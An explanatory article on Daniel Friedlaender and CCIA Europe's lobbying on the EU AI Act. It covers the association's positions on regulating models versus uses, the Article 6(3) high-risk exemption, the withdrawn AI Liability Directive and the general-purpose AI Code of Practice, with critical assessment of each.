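# Daniel Friedlaender and CCIA Europe's lobbying on the EU AI Act

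## Who Daniel Friedlaender is, whom CCIA Europe represents and what the AI Act requires

Daniel Friedlaender heads CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US-based trade association of technology companies. Since September 2023 he has led the office's lobbying on European Union technology law. Much of that work has concerned the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. CCIA Europe has tried to narrow what the Act covers, soften the code that spells out duties for the makers of large AI models, and postpone compliance deadlines. Some of the association's statements on these subjects came from Friedlaender's colleagues, and others date from before his arrival.

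### Career and stated aims

Friedlaender, a Swiss and Canadian national, has worked in public affairs for more than 20 years. According to his CCIA biography page, *Daniel Friedlaender*, he started as a political staffer in Canada, then moved to Europe, where he worked in strategic communications and later represented the global recording industry. In 2016 the broadcaster Sky, later part of the US group Comcast, hired him to open its Brussels office. He ran the office as Sky's European affairs director, chaired the European VoD Coalition, a group for video-on-demand services, and sat on the board of the Association of Commercial Television. He holds a master's degree from the College of Europe and an executive MBA from Imperial College. On copyright, content owners such as record labels and broadcasters have often opposed the kind of online platform he now represents.

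On 20 September 2023, CCIA (2023) announced Friedlaender's appointment as senior vice president and head of office. He did not mention AI in the release, but said that after a "plethora" of new EU digital rules, Europeans needed to see tangible benefits. He said his years in heavily regulated sectors had taught him that regulation should not become an "extra layer of red tape" or a form of protectionism. He also wanted to build coalitions with other industries and with civil society.

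Three years later, CCIA repeated both complaints in *Lithuania Encouraged to Resist Tech Protectionism and Deliver on EU Simplification* (2026), addressed to the next government due to chair the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws. CCIA (2026) still quoted Friedlaender as head of CCIA Europe on 30 September that year, when it announced three new staff.

### Who speaks for the association

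CCIA Europe's statements from before September 2023 date from when Christian Borggreen headed the office. He joined CCIA in August 2014 from the US Mission to the EU, where he had been a policy adviser since 2010, according to *Christian Borggreen*, a profile on the website of the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the AI Liability Directive, a bill to ease civil claims for harm from AI, in September 2022. The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023. Friedlaender took over roughly three months before the end of the Act's trilogues, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree the text of a law.

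Friedlaender's colleague Boniface de Champris, a senior policy manager, joined CCIA Europe from a public affairs agency in 2023 and took responsibility for its AI advocacy, according to Lexxion's *Boniface de Champris*. Alexandre Roure is head of policy and deputy head of office. He joined in 2017 from BSA | The Software Alliance, another technology trade body, according to the speaker profile *Mr Alexandre Roure*.

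CCIA's press releases usually separate the association's own text from quotations, which follow a line naming the speaker. On 17 September 2026, for example, CCIA (2026) criticised the Kids Act, a Commission proposal for age limits on social media, AI chatbots and other online services. In the unsigned text, CCIA warned that the proposal overlaps with the AI Act. Friedlaender, in his own quotation, complained of "legal overlap and duplication" without naming the AI Act, and most of what he said concerns privacy. Crediting him with every line of such a release would therefore misquote him, though as head of office he presumably answers for all of it.

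### Members, staff and money

CCIA was founded in 1972 and has its main office in Washington, with others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. It describes itself as a not-for-profit association for "a broad cross section of communications and technology firms" and says its members employ more than 1.6 million workers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two non-profit groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, call it a "Big Tech lobby organisation" in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026).

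CCIA's members are varied and have different stakes in the AI Act. In Borggreen's time, CCIA welcomed Samsung Electronics and Zebra Technologies, which makes barcode scanners. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, lists CCIA among its trade associations, and in March 2026 CCIA welcomed Nscale, which builds computing infrastructure for AI. The Act's duties for model makers apply directly to companies that develop large models. Nscale sells computing capacity that others use to train and run models, and has more to gain from customers' demand than from the wording of any one duty.

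The Brussels office opened in 2009, and CCIA once described it as a "four person" office. LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)* republishes data from the EU Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their budgets and staff. It shows four full-time lobbyists and spending of €400,000 to €499,999 for 2018, and counts 49 meetings with the Commission in data up to September 2021. These figures predate Friedlaender and are no guide to the present budget. CCIA (2026) announced two new policy managers in February 2026, which, with the three recruits of September, makes five hires in one year, compared with the four lobbyists declared for 2018.

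The largest technology companies also lobby for themselves, and with far more money. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation critical of corporate power, puts the combined spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft on influencing EU technology rules at more than €35 million in 2025. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which uses declarations as of 11 May 2026, lists lobbying budgets of at least €10 million for Meta, €9 million for Amazon and €8 million for Apple. An association also lets companies present a common position, and it can speak for those that may not want to speak alone.

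The usual figures for the digital industry's total spending on EU lobbying come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which have added up organisations' declarations every two years. Their totals were €97 million a year in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Stieffatre's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). For the 2023 total, the researchers summed the Transparency Register entries of 651 companies and business associations that lobby on EU digital policy, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) explains. Organisations declare a range, not an exact sum, and the researchers used the lower end of each range, except in the smallest category (under €10,000), where they used the middle. They therefore call their total conservative.

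It is conservative only if the declarations are honest and complete, but organisations may declare too much or too little. In its 2026 study, LobbyControl complained that the register is full of inaccurate data and found at least 16 implausibly high budgets among 189 declarations of €1 million or more.

The 2025 count covered 733 organisations, according to TechCentral.ie (2025), which is 82 more than in 2023. Average declared spending thus rose from about €174,000 to €206,000, or 19 per cent, while the total rose by 34 per cent. If the 82 additional organisations had each spent the 2023 average, they would account for about €14 million of the €38 million increase. This calculation is crude, since newcomers may well be smaller than the rest, but it suggests that bigger budgets explain more of the rise than the additional organisations do. The number of lobbyists, in full-time equivalents,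 rose from 699 to 890, according to The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Replying in the same article, the director-general of DigitalEurope, another large trade association, attributed her group's growth to the digitalisation of industries such as manufacturing and health care.

The register does not break spending down by law, so these figures do not show how much went to opposing the AI Act. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) lists Telefonica, Qualcomm and Samsung among the ten largest spenders, and these companies also lobby on telecoms and chips. The €151 million shows the scale of the industry's presence in Brussels, but not what CCIA Europe spent on AI.

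### How it lobbies

Press releases are CCIA's most visible tool and probably its cheapest. The *White Papers* page of its online library lists others, including written submissions, coalition letters, joint statements and research, such as a study of European start-ups with venture capital funding. Its submissions to the Commission's public consultations can be precise. In one that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote, CCIA asked the Commission to confirm that companies may train AI on personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", a legal ground in EU data protection law that does not require a person's consent. The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that puts allegations to companies, invited CCIA to answer the two groups' analysis and reported that it did not respond.

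CCIA Europe also holds the European AI Roundtable, a discussion forum, and runs a public campaign under the slogan "Simplify EU Tech Rules. Unlock Innovation." Its article *Tech Founders Warn EU Digital Rulebook Is Slowing Innovation at Amsterdam Event* (2026) describes an event on 30 June 2026 where DutchBasecamp presented a report on technology founders. In the report, 79 per cent of European founders said that regulatory friction had had a major impact on their business. CCIA Europe calls the research independent, but the launch was part of its own campaign. The figure also reflects founders' opinions of digital rules in general, so it is weak evidence about the AI Act.

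Ireland requires lobbyists to report private meetings, and Lobbying.ie's *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)* lists a meeting with James Geoghegan, a member of the Irish parliament. The subjects included the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, and how long businesses would have to comply.

### What the AI Act requires

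The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. It also applies to firms outside the EU that sell AI systems or models there, which is why CCIA, an association based in Washington, takes such an interest in it. The rest of this section describes the law as the EU adopted it in 2024.

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, in which the duties on an AI system grow with the harm its use could do. Article 5 bans the uses considered most harmful, such as social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and (with exceptions for medicine and safety) software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils. The Act places almost no duties on systems at the bottom of the scale, such as spam filters. In between, Article 50 requires openness about some uses. A chatbot's provider must make sure that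 users know they are dealing with a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

Most of the Act's text and most of the expected cost concern high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk if it serves a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, border control or policing. So can a system that is, or is part of, a product such as a medical device or a lift that already needs an outside safety check under a law listed in Annex I. Article 6 exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people.

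The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, enable human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is a self-assessment for most Annex III uses. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling for banned practices is €35 million or 7 per cent.

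It is hard to engineer a system to a word like "appropriate", so harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into procedures and tests. These are European technical standards, in this case from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. They are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without one, the company must work out for itself what compliance means and defend its answer to a regulator. For some biometric systems, it must also bring in an outside assessor. If a standard is late, companies must still meet the legal requirements but lack the easiest way to show that they do.

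The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A GPAI model can do many different tasks and go into many different products. Because it has no single use that would determine its risk tier, the Act puts duties on its provider regardless of what customers later do with it. The provider must draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

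Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable GPAI models. Article 51 presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numerical values) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, C is about 6.3 × 10²⁴, just under the line. With 405 billion parameters and the same text it is about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well over.

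A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises all GPAI providers. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show compliance until harmonised standards exist.

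### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Some news reports give June 2024, probably because the regulation is dated 13 June, when the Parliament and the Council signed it. Hardly any duties applied to companies at first, since Article 113 phased them in over the following three years.

| Date | What was to start applying under the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses; a duty to give staff a basic understanding of AI |
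| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new GPAI models; rules on supervisory authorities and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including duties for high-risk systems under Annex III; the Commission's power to fine GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in products under Annex I; deadline for GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

GPAI providers therefore had a year in which the duties applied to their new models but the Commission could not yet fine them. For providers of high-risk systems, the duties and penalties were to take effect together, in August 2026 for a hiring tool and August 2027 for a medical device, until the AI Omnibus moved both dates.

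## What the law should cover: the AI Act negotiations and AI liability

From 2021 to early 2024, CCIA Europe's main argument on the AI Act was that the law should regulate particular uses of AI that could do serious harm, not the underlying technology. The association called this the risk-based approach and cited the Commission's original proposal as the example to follow.

### From welcome to complaint

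When the Commission presented that proposal in April 2021, Christian Borggreen, then head of the Brussels office, said CCIA was "encouraged by the EU's risk-based approach". He hoped lawmakers would clarify and target the text further "to avoid unnecessary red tape".

The proposal set no separate duties for AI models with many possible uses. In late 2022, shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the Council proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the details to the Commission. Parliament went further in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). It included duties for "foundation models", the usual term at the time for what the final Act calls GPAI models. Their providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable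 risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) pointed out that these duties would apply whatever the model's risk category.

On the day of the vote, CCIA Europe accused Parliament of "a clear departure from the Act's original risk-based approach". It wrote in its press release, *AI Act* (2023), that the law should "only regulate specific applications of AI systems that pose a clear threat". The release quotes Boniface de Champris; Friedlaender did not join the association until September.

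The charge was right about models, since Parliament did attach duties to a technology before anyone had put it to a risky use. It was much weaker on high-risk systems. The Commission had wanted to treat every system with a listed use as high-risk, and Parliament wanted to add the condition that the system pose a significant risk of harm. "Clear threat" is also a stricter test than the Commission's, because the 2021 proposal required chatbots to tell users that they were dealing with a machine even if the chatbot threatened nobody. By June 2023 CCIA Europe was therefore asking for a narrower law than the one it had welcomed.

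### The trilogues

In July, CCIA Europe sent the negotiators twelve recommendations in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023). It preferred the Council's text on models, which concentrated on high-risk uses, and wanted to keep that text's exemption for providers who forbid all high-risk uses in their instructions. It rejected Parliament's demand for a public summary of copyrighted training data, arguing that this "would amount to disclosing all the content on the internet". That was an exaggeration, since Parliament had asked for a summary, not the data.

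Other points in the paper were more careful. The association warned that the wording of Parliament's proposed ban on emotion recognition at work could outlaw alarms that wake drivers who are dozing off. It also feared that the high-risk category for allocating tasks to workers would include call-centre software that routes calls by language.

On 29 September, nine days after CCIA announced Friedlaender's appointment, CCIA Europe led 15 associations in a *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). The signatories asked lawmakers to cover foundation models only "if used for high-risk applications". They also wanted developers to be able to forbid such uses or limit their liability for what third parties did.

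Friedlaender set out his own view in CCIA Europe's *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023), a letter of 19 October to the Spanish presidency of the Council and three members of Parliament. By then the negotiators were considering several tiers of duties, with the strictest for "very capable foundation models". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) cites an estimate by The Future Society that about ten providers, including Google, Meta and Amazon, would have fallen into the top tier. All three were CCIA members, as Fortune (2023) reported.

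Friedlaender objected to "asymmetric" duties, which would apply only to a few providers or models. He argued that harm depends on how people use a model and that a small company can cause huge damage. A threshold based on training compute or user numbers would be arbitrary, he said, and would become a "glass ceiling" because companies would hesitate to grow past it. He also pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Lawmakers had debated for 18 months which services should face its strictest rules, and some governments still thought that risky services were not covered. Negotiators on the AI Act had only weeks to make a similar decision.

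Support came from France, Germany and Italy. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports that in November they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, arguing that the risks lie in applications and not in the technology. France and Germany had domestic AI companies to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. A technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on the issue, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported. The same day, CCIA and five other associations published a *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), which opposed classifying models as "highly capable" or "high impact" by criteria with no clear link to risk.

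### Should the law regulate models or only their uses?

One argument for regulating only the uses of AI is that the same model can summarise meeting notes or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which a customer intends. CCIA Europe used the example of ChatGPT and its underlying model, GPT-3, to argue that whoever runs the application best understands its purpose and users, and so should label its output. Rules for uses may also stay relevant longer, because uses such as hiring will outlast today's model designs.

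Opponents argue that a flaw in a model passes into every product built on it. Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that biases in training data risk being "baked into the systems". Suppose ten small firms build hiring tools on one model that underrates applicants with foreign names. If the law covers only the tools, each firm must find the same fault, and none can inspect the training data or retrain the model. The model's developer could look for the fault once for all ten. For the same reason, the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposed the exemption CCIA Europe wanted, writing that developers should not be able to shed responsibility with a "boilerplate legal disclaimer".

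CCIA Europe accepted part of this. In July it agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should give technical documentation and assistance to the companies that build on them, and in November it called for a formal mechanism for sharing information on models' capabilities and limits. The disagreement was therefore over whether developers must also look for risks and reduce them. Information is of limited use to a customer who cannot change the model, so for faults that arise in training, the case for some duties on developers seems stronger than the case against.

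Friedlaender's argument about size is harder to dismiss, but it confuses the size of a model with the size of the company behind it. Training compute measures only the model, so a start-up that trained a very large model would cross the threshold too. If small models can do as much damage as large ones, as he wrote, that is also a reason to cover more models. His better point was that compute is a crude measure of danger. The final Act allows for this by treating the threshold as a presumption rather than a fixed line.

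### The deal of 8 December 2023

The negotiators settled on both kinds of rule. In *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament's research service describes the result as a law that regulates AI systems by their risks and GPAI models by their capabilities. The table compares some of Parliament's additions with CCIA Europe's July 2023 requests and the 2024 text.

| Parliament's addition | CCIA Europe's request | Final text |
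|---|---|---|
| Duties to reduce risks for all foundation models | Limit duties to high-risk uses | Documentation duties for most GPAI models; duties to reduce risks only for those with systemic risk |
| Public summary of copyrighted training data | Delete | Kept, and widened to training content in general |
| Large platforms' recommender systems as high-risk | Delete | Dropped |
| Systems meant to influence elections as high-risk | Delete | Kept |
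| Notice to an authority before a provider uses the high-risk exemption | Make it voluntary | Replaced by documentation and registration |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work | Exempt safety uses | Kept, with exceptions for medicine and safety |
| Ban on real-time biometric identification in public spaces | Limit it to public authorities | Limited to law enforcement, with exceptions |
| Ban on exporting prohibited systems | Delete | Dropped |

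CCIA Europe thus got much of what it had asked for on bans and high-risk uses, but far less on models and copyright. It still responded harshly in *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023). "Regrettably speed seems to have prevailed over quality," Friedlaender said, "with potentially disastrous consequences for the European economy." In the unsigned text, the association warned of an exodus of AI companies and talent.

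The complaint about speed has some merit. A Council of the EU (2023) paper for the last trilogue lists twelve topics, including foundation models, on which the negotiators still had to reach political agreement. They also left much of the detail for later. Article 6 gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems are high-risk, and in May 2026 it was still consulting on a draft. But by the last trilogue, lawmakers had been working on the Act for more than two and a half years and had argued about general-purpose AI for at least a year.

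Friedlaender forecast economic disaster the day after the deal, with the technical drafting still to come, and the release contains no estimate to support the forecast. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker reacted just as quickly but more favourably. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) called the agreement "extremely important", although he too criticised its treatment of foundation models. By February 2024, when the member states approved the final text, CCIA Europe had softened its tone. De Champris told Brussels Signal, in *Not so smart*, that many rules "remain unclear" and that much would depend on how the EU put them into practice.

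### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The one improvement that CCIA Europe singled out for praise in December was that developers could show that their system "does not pose a high risk". This became Article 6(3). A system with a use listed in Annex III escapes the high-risk duties if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
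- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it prepares the ground for an assessment.

None of them helps a system that profiles people.

Annex III covers systems that determine admission to schools and universities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reads each application and files it under the level the applicant has applied for. The tool makes no judgement about the applicant, so it performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. The provider must write down why the tool is exempt and register it, but need not carry out the conformity assessment or meet the other high-risk duties.

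If the provider adds a score that ranks the applications, that score is a value judgement that can influence the decision, so the task is no longer merely procedural. If the tool also uses applicants' personal data to predict how well each would do in the course, it is profiling them. Data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance, health or behaviour. None of the four conditions can exempt a tool that does this.

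The profiling rule can also cover tools that look harmless. In another of the Commission's examples, a system checks whether recruiters have departed from a company's past hiring patterns. This could meet the third condition, but the system is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A provider cannot avoid this classification by adding a human reviewer or by splitting a tool into modules that each look procedural. In October 2023, DOT Europe (2023), another trade association, had asked for profiling to count only if it had significant legal effects on people, but the final text contains no such limit.

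Critics objected that the provider makes the first judgement about its own product. More than a hundred civil society organisations called the exemption a "dangerous loophole" during the trilogues. Parliament's legal service wrote that an earlier draft left producers "wide room" to decide for themselves, as Corporate Europe Observatory reported. Negotiators later changed that draft, and the ban on exempting profiling rules out many of the worst cases. CCIA Europe answered that the risk of high penalties already gives companies a strong reason to classify their systems correctly. This is only true if someone is likely to notice a wrong classification. Registration gives the authorities a list to check, so it is a sensible compromise between the compulsory notice that Parliament wanted and the voluntary one that CCIA Europe proposed.

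### Who met the lawmakers

Corporate Europe Observatory blamed such concessions on unequal access. It found that industry had 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) registered in 2023 (67 per cent), and 84 of the 97 that senior Commission officials held that year (87 per cent). Civil society had about one in ten of the MEPs' meetings and 12 of the Commission's.

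For the Parliament, the researchers used entries that Parltrack, a project that collects parliamentary data, had gathered by 12 October 2023. They counted a meeting as AI-related if its title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, and they used public information to sort the lobbyists into groups. The method depends on what MEPs chose to register and counts every meeting equally, whatever its length or result. The "industry" group includes any company or trade association, European or American.

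The figures are good evidence that business had far more access than its critics did, but they are poor evidence about CCIA Europe, which the study does not mention. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most meetings with MEPs. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before Parliament's vote in June, and the data end about three weeks after CCIA announced Friedlaender's appointment.

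### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, but it gives people few rights to claim compensation when harm occurs. The AI Liability Directive would have kept each country's rules on who is liable but changed how a claimant could prove a case.

If an employer rejects an applicant because a hiring tool wrongly ranked her low, ordinary fault-based rules require her to prove that the company was at fault and that its fault caused her a loss before she can win damages. Most of the evidence is in the company's files. Article 3 of the proposal would have let a court order the release of evidence about a high-risk system once she had shown that her claim was plausible. The court would have had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate and take trade secrets into account.

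Article 4 created a rebuttable presumption of causation. If the claimant proved the company's fault, such as a breach of a relevant duty under the AI Act, the court could presume that the fault had led to the tool's output. She would still have to show that the output caused her loss, and the company could rebut the presumption with evidence. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link between fault and output.

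On 29 January 2025, CCIA Europe and 11 other associations, including groups for medical technology and pharmaceuticals, published *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). They mainly argued that the EU should see how its newly revised Product Liability Directive worked before adding more rules. That directive makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and the revision extended it to software and AI. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The associations also said that the proposed AI Liability Directive would overlap with other laws and disrupt the contracts by which companies divide liability among themselves.

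The two laws did not cover the same harm, although it is reasonable to want to test one before passing the other. Cristina Frattone, a legal scholar, explains in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that the Product Liability Directive covers personal injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or violations of personality rights. It could help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, but probably not the rejected job applicant.

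The associations' evidence was also weaker than they suggested. They said that Parliament's research service had confirmed "the absence of evidence of a clear legal gap". By their own account, the service had found the Commission's impact assessment unclear on how the two directives fitted together, which does not show that there was no gap. In September 2024 the same service published a study that proposed extending the liability directive to general-purpose AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the bill.

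CCIA Europe's position on liability is also hard to reconcile with its argument about the AI Act. It had asked lawmakers to address concrete harm and leave the technology alone, and liability applies only once someone can point to actual harm. The association could reply that the prospect of lawsuits affects developers long before any harm occurs, and that the presumption also covered uses that were not high-risk.

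The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI liability directive, and formally did so that October. CCIA Europe called the decision "positive and welcome" in *Tech Welcomes Red Tape Cutting Efforts by EU Commission* (2025). Friedlaender did not mention the directive in his own quotation. He praised the Commission's willingness to review past work and said that withdrawing legislation "should become normal in a well functioning EU". But he called the process "haphazard" because the Commission had also dropped a proposal on patents that CCIA Europe supported.

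Axel Voss, the German MEP in charge of the bill, blamed lobbying for the withdrawal. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that big technology companies were "terrified" of being held accountable and that the Commission had "caved". Voss does not habitually criticise industry, and in 2023 he had opposed a plan to class systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Civil society organisations protested in an open letter to the Commission. Frattone thought the withdrawal would hurt victims more than businesses, though she did not think the proposal was good as it stood. Its thresholds were vague, and one recital suggested that it would not apply where a person made the final decision on an AI system's advice. The employer in the hiring example could have said that a person made the final decision. Peter Craddock, a lawyer interviewed by IAPP, was less worried. He said victims can still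 sue under national law, and the differences between countries do not usually change the outcome much.

The Commission's official reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement". This is plausible, since EU countries have long struggled to agree on common liability rules, and MEPs had disagreed in December 2024 about whether this proposal was needed. Parliament's internal market committee also called it premature and unnecessary, but only in May 2025, after the announcement. Poland, which chaired the Council at the time of the announcement, had been willing to continue the work.

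American pressure is another possible cause. The announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance attacked EU technology rules. Frattone accepts that this may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The associations' statement appeared only 13 days before the announcement, so it can hardly have caused the decision by itself. Industry's longer campaign may well have made it easier for the Commission to give up on the proposal.

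## The campaign over the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The 2023 deal on the AI Act imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models but gave little detail. Every provider needs a copyright policy, for example, and providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, but the Act does not define a good policy or an adequate evaluation. Lawmakers left those details to a voluntary Code of Practice. CCIA Europe had failed to keep duties for models out of the law, and the code gave it another opportunity to limit them.

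### How the experts drafted the code

Article 56 of the Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August, when the first duties for GPAI models began to apply. It appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former MEP. About 1,000 participants could comment in writing and attend plenary sessions or workshops.

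The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers and another 16 for those whose models pose systemic risk. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks late.

The Code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency chapter includes a form on which providers document their models, and the copyright chapter sets out what their copyright policy should contain. Both apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these companies must describe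 the systemic risks, decide how much risk is acceptable and estimate when future models might exceed the highest risk tiers.

Companies that sign the code must still obey the Act, but they can use the code to show that they do. A company may sign only some chapters, but must then prove by other means that it meets the remaining duties. It may withdraw its signature at any time.

### What CCIA Europe said at each stage

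On 16 October 2024, before any draft of the code existed, CCIA Europe held the second European AI Roundtable, with guests from AI companies, universities, governments, EU institutions and civil society. Friedlaender called the code "a make-or-break moment for AI innovation in Europe". He argued for a code with clear and lasting guidelines, saying that without them European AI companies might become discouraged and others would hesitate to enter the EU market.

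The sharper criticism that day came from Yann Padova, a lawyer at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati who had co-written a study on the code. CCIA Europe's *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the four risks he saw: too many participants, discussions outside the Act's scope, third-party audits that the Act does not require, and the use of consultants for the AI Office's core work. The release gives copyright law and internal risk management as examples of topics outside the Act's scope. Neither example is convincing, because Article 53 requires a copyright policy and Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions risk-management policies for dealing with systemic risk.

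CCIA Europe became much more hostile when the second draft appeared in December. Its unsigned *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) warned that the code could become "an undemocratic vehicle that overturns the AI Act's legislative process". It complained that the drafters had revived two ideas that legislators had explicitly rejected: mandatory third-party assessment, and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. Boniface de Champris, quoted there, added that the draft would endanger trade secrets and that developers might not sign the code.

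The complaint about size continues Friedlaender's 2023 argument against "asymmetric" duties. But legislators had accepted some asymmetry in Article 56(5), which requires reporting commitments under a code to reflect "differences in size and capacity" among the participants.

In March 2025 De Champris, speaking for the association, saw "limited progress" in the next draft but said that "serious issues remain", Kroet reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. In July he told the press that the final code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". He accepted that the experts had made the safety measures clearer, but complained that the Commission's accompanying guidelines were still missing. The Commission published them about a week later.

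### Outside evaluation of models

CCIA Europe objected to external assessment at every stage. Article 55 requires tests of models with systemic risk but does not specify who should carry them out. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Parliament's 2023 position had suggested involving independent experts, but the final articles on models leave this out. CCIA Europe was therefore right that legislators chose not to require external assessment, but it overstated the case in saying they had "explicitly rejected" it, because they kept it as an option.

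The code makes that option the normal procedure. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, summarises the final rule. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless they can show that a model is as safe as one already proven safe or cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include access to a model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safety measures.

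The requirement stayed in successive drafts despite industry's protests. In March, DOT Europe's policy director, Elias Papadopoulos, still objected to "mandatory third-party risk assessment" before and after a model's release. In July, de Champris again cited external evaluations as his example of a disproportionate measure.

Outside testers may find faults that a developer has overlooked or would prefer not to find. They also create a security risk, because a model without its safeguards would be attractive to thieves. De Champris had warned in December of measures that "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models", but did not say which ones. The code addresses the risk of theft by holding evaluators to strict security and confidentiality rules. With these rules and the two exceptions, the burden seems reasonable for companies that can afford to train such models, even though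 it is heavier than the Act strictly requires.

### Copyright

Article 53 requires a copyright policy that must, in particular, identify and respect opt-outs, which let authors and publishers forbid text and data mining of their works, including for AI training. Copyright is therefore within the code's scope, and the dispute is about how much detail the code may add.

The final chapter commits signatories not to bypass paywalls and to keep their web crawlers away from sites known for piracy. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt, a file that lists what a website's owner doesn't want crawlers to visit. Mondaq's *EU's AI Code of Practice*, a legal commentary, concludes that the code "tightens" the Act's requirement. But the rules on paywalls and piracy follow fairly directly from existing law, because the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining covers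 only works the user can lawfully access.

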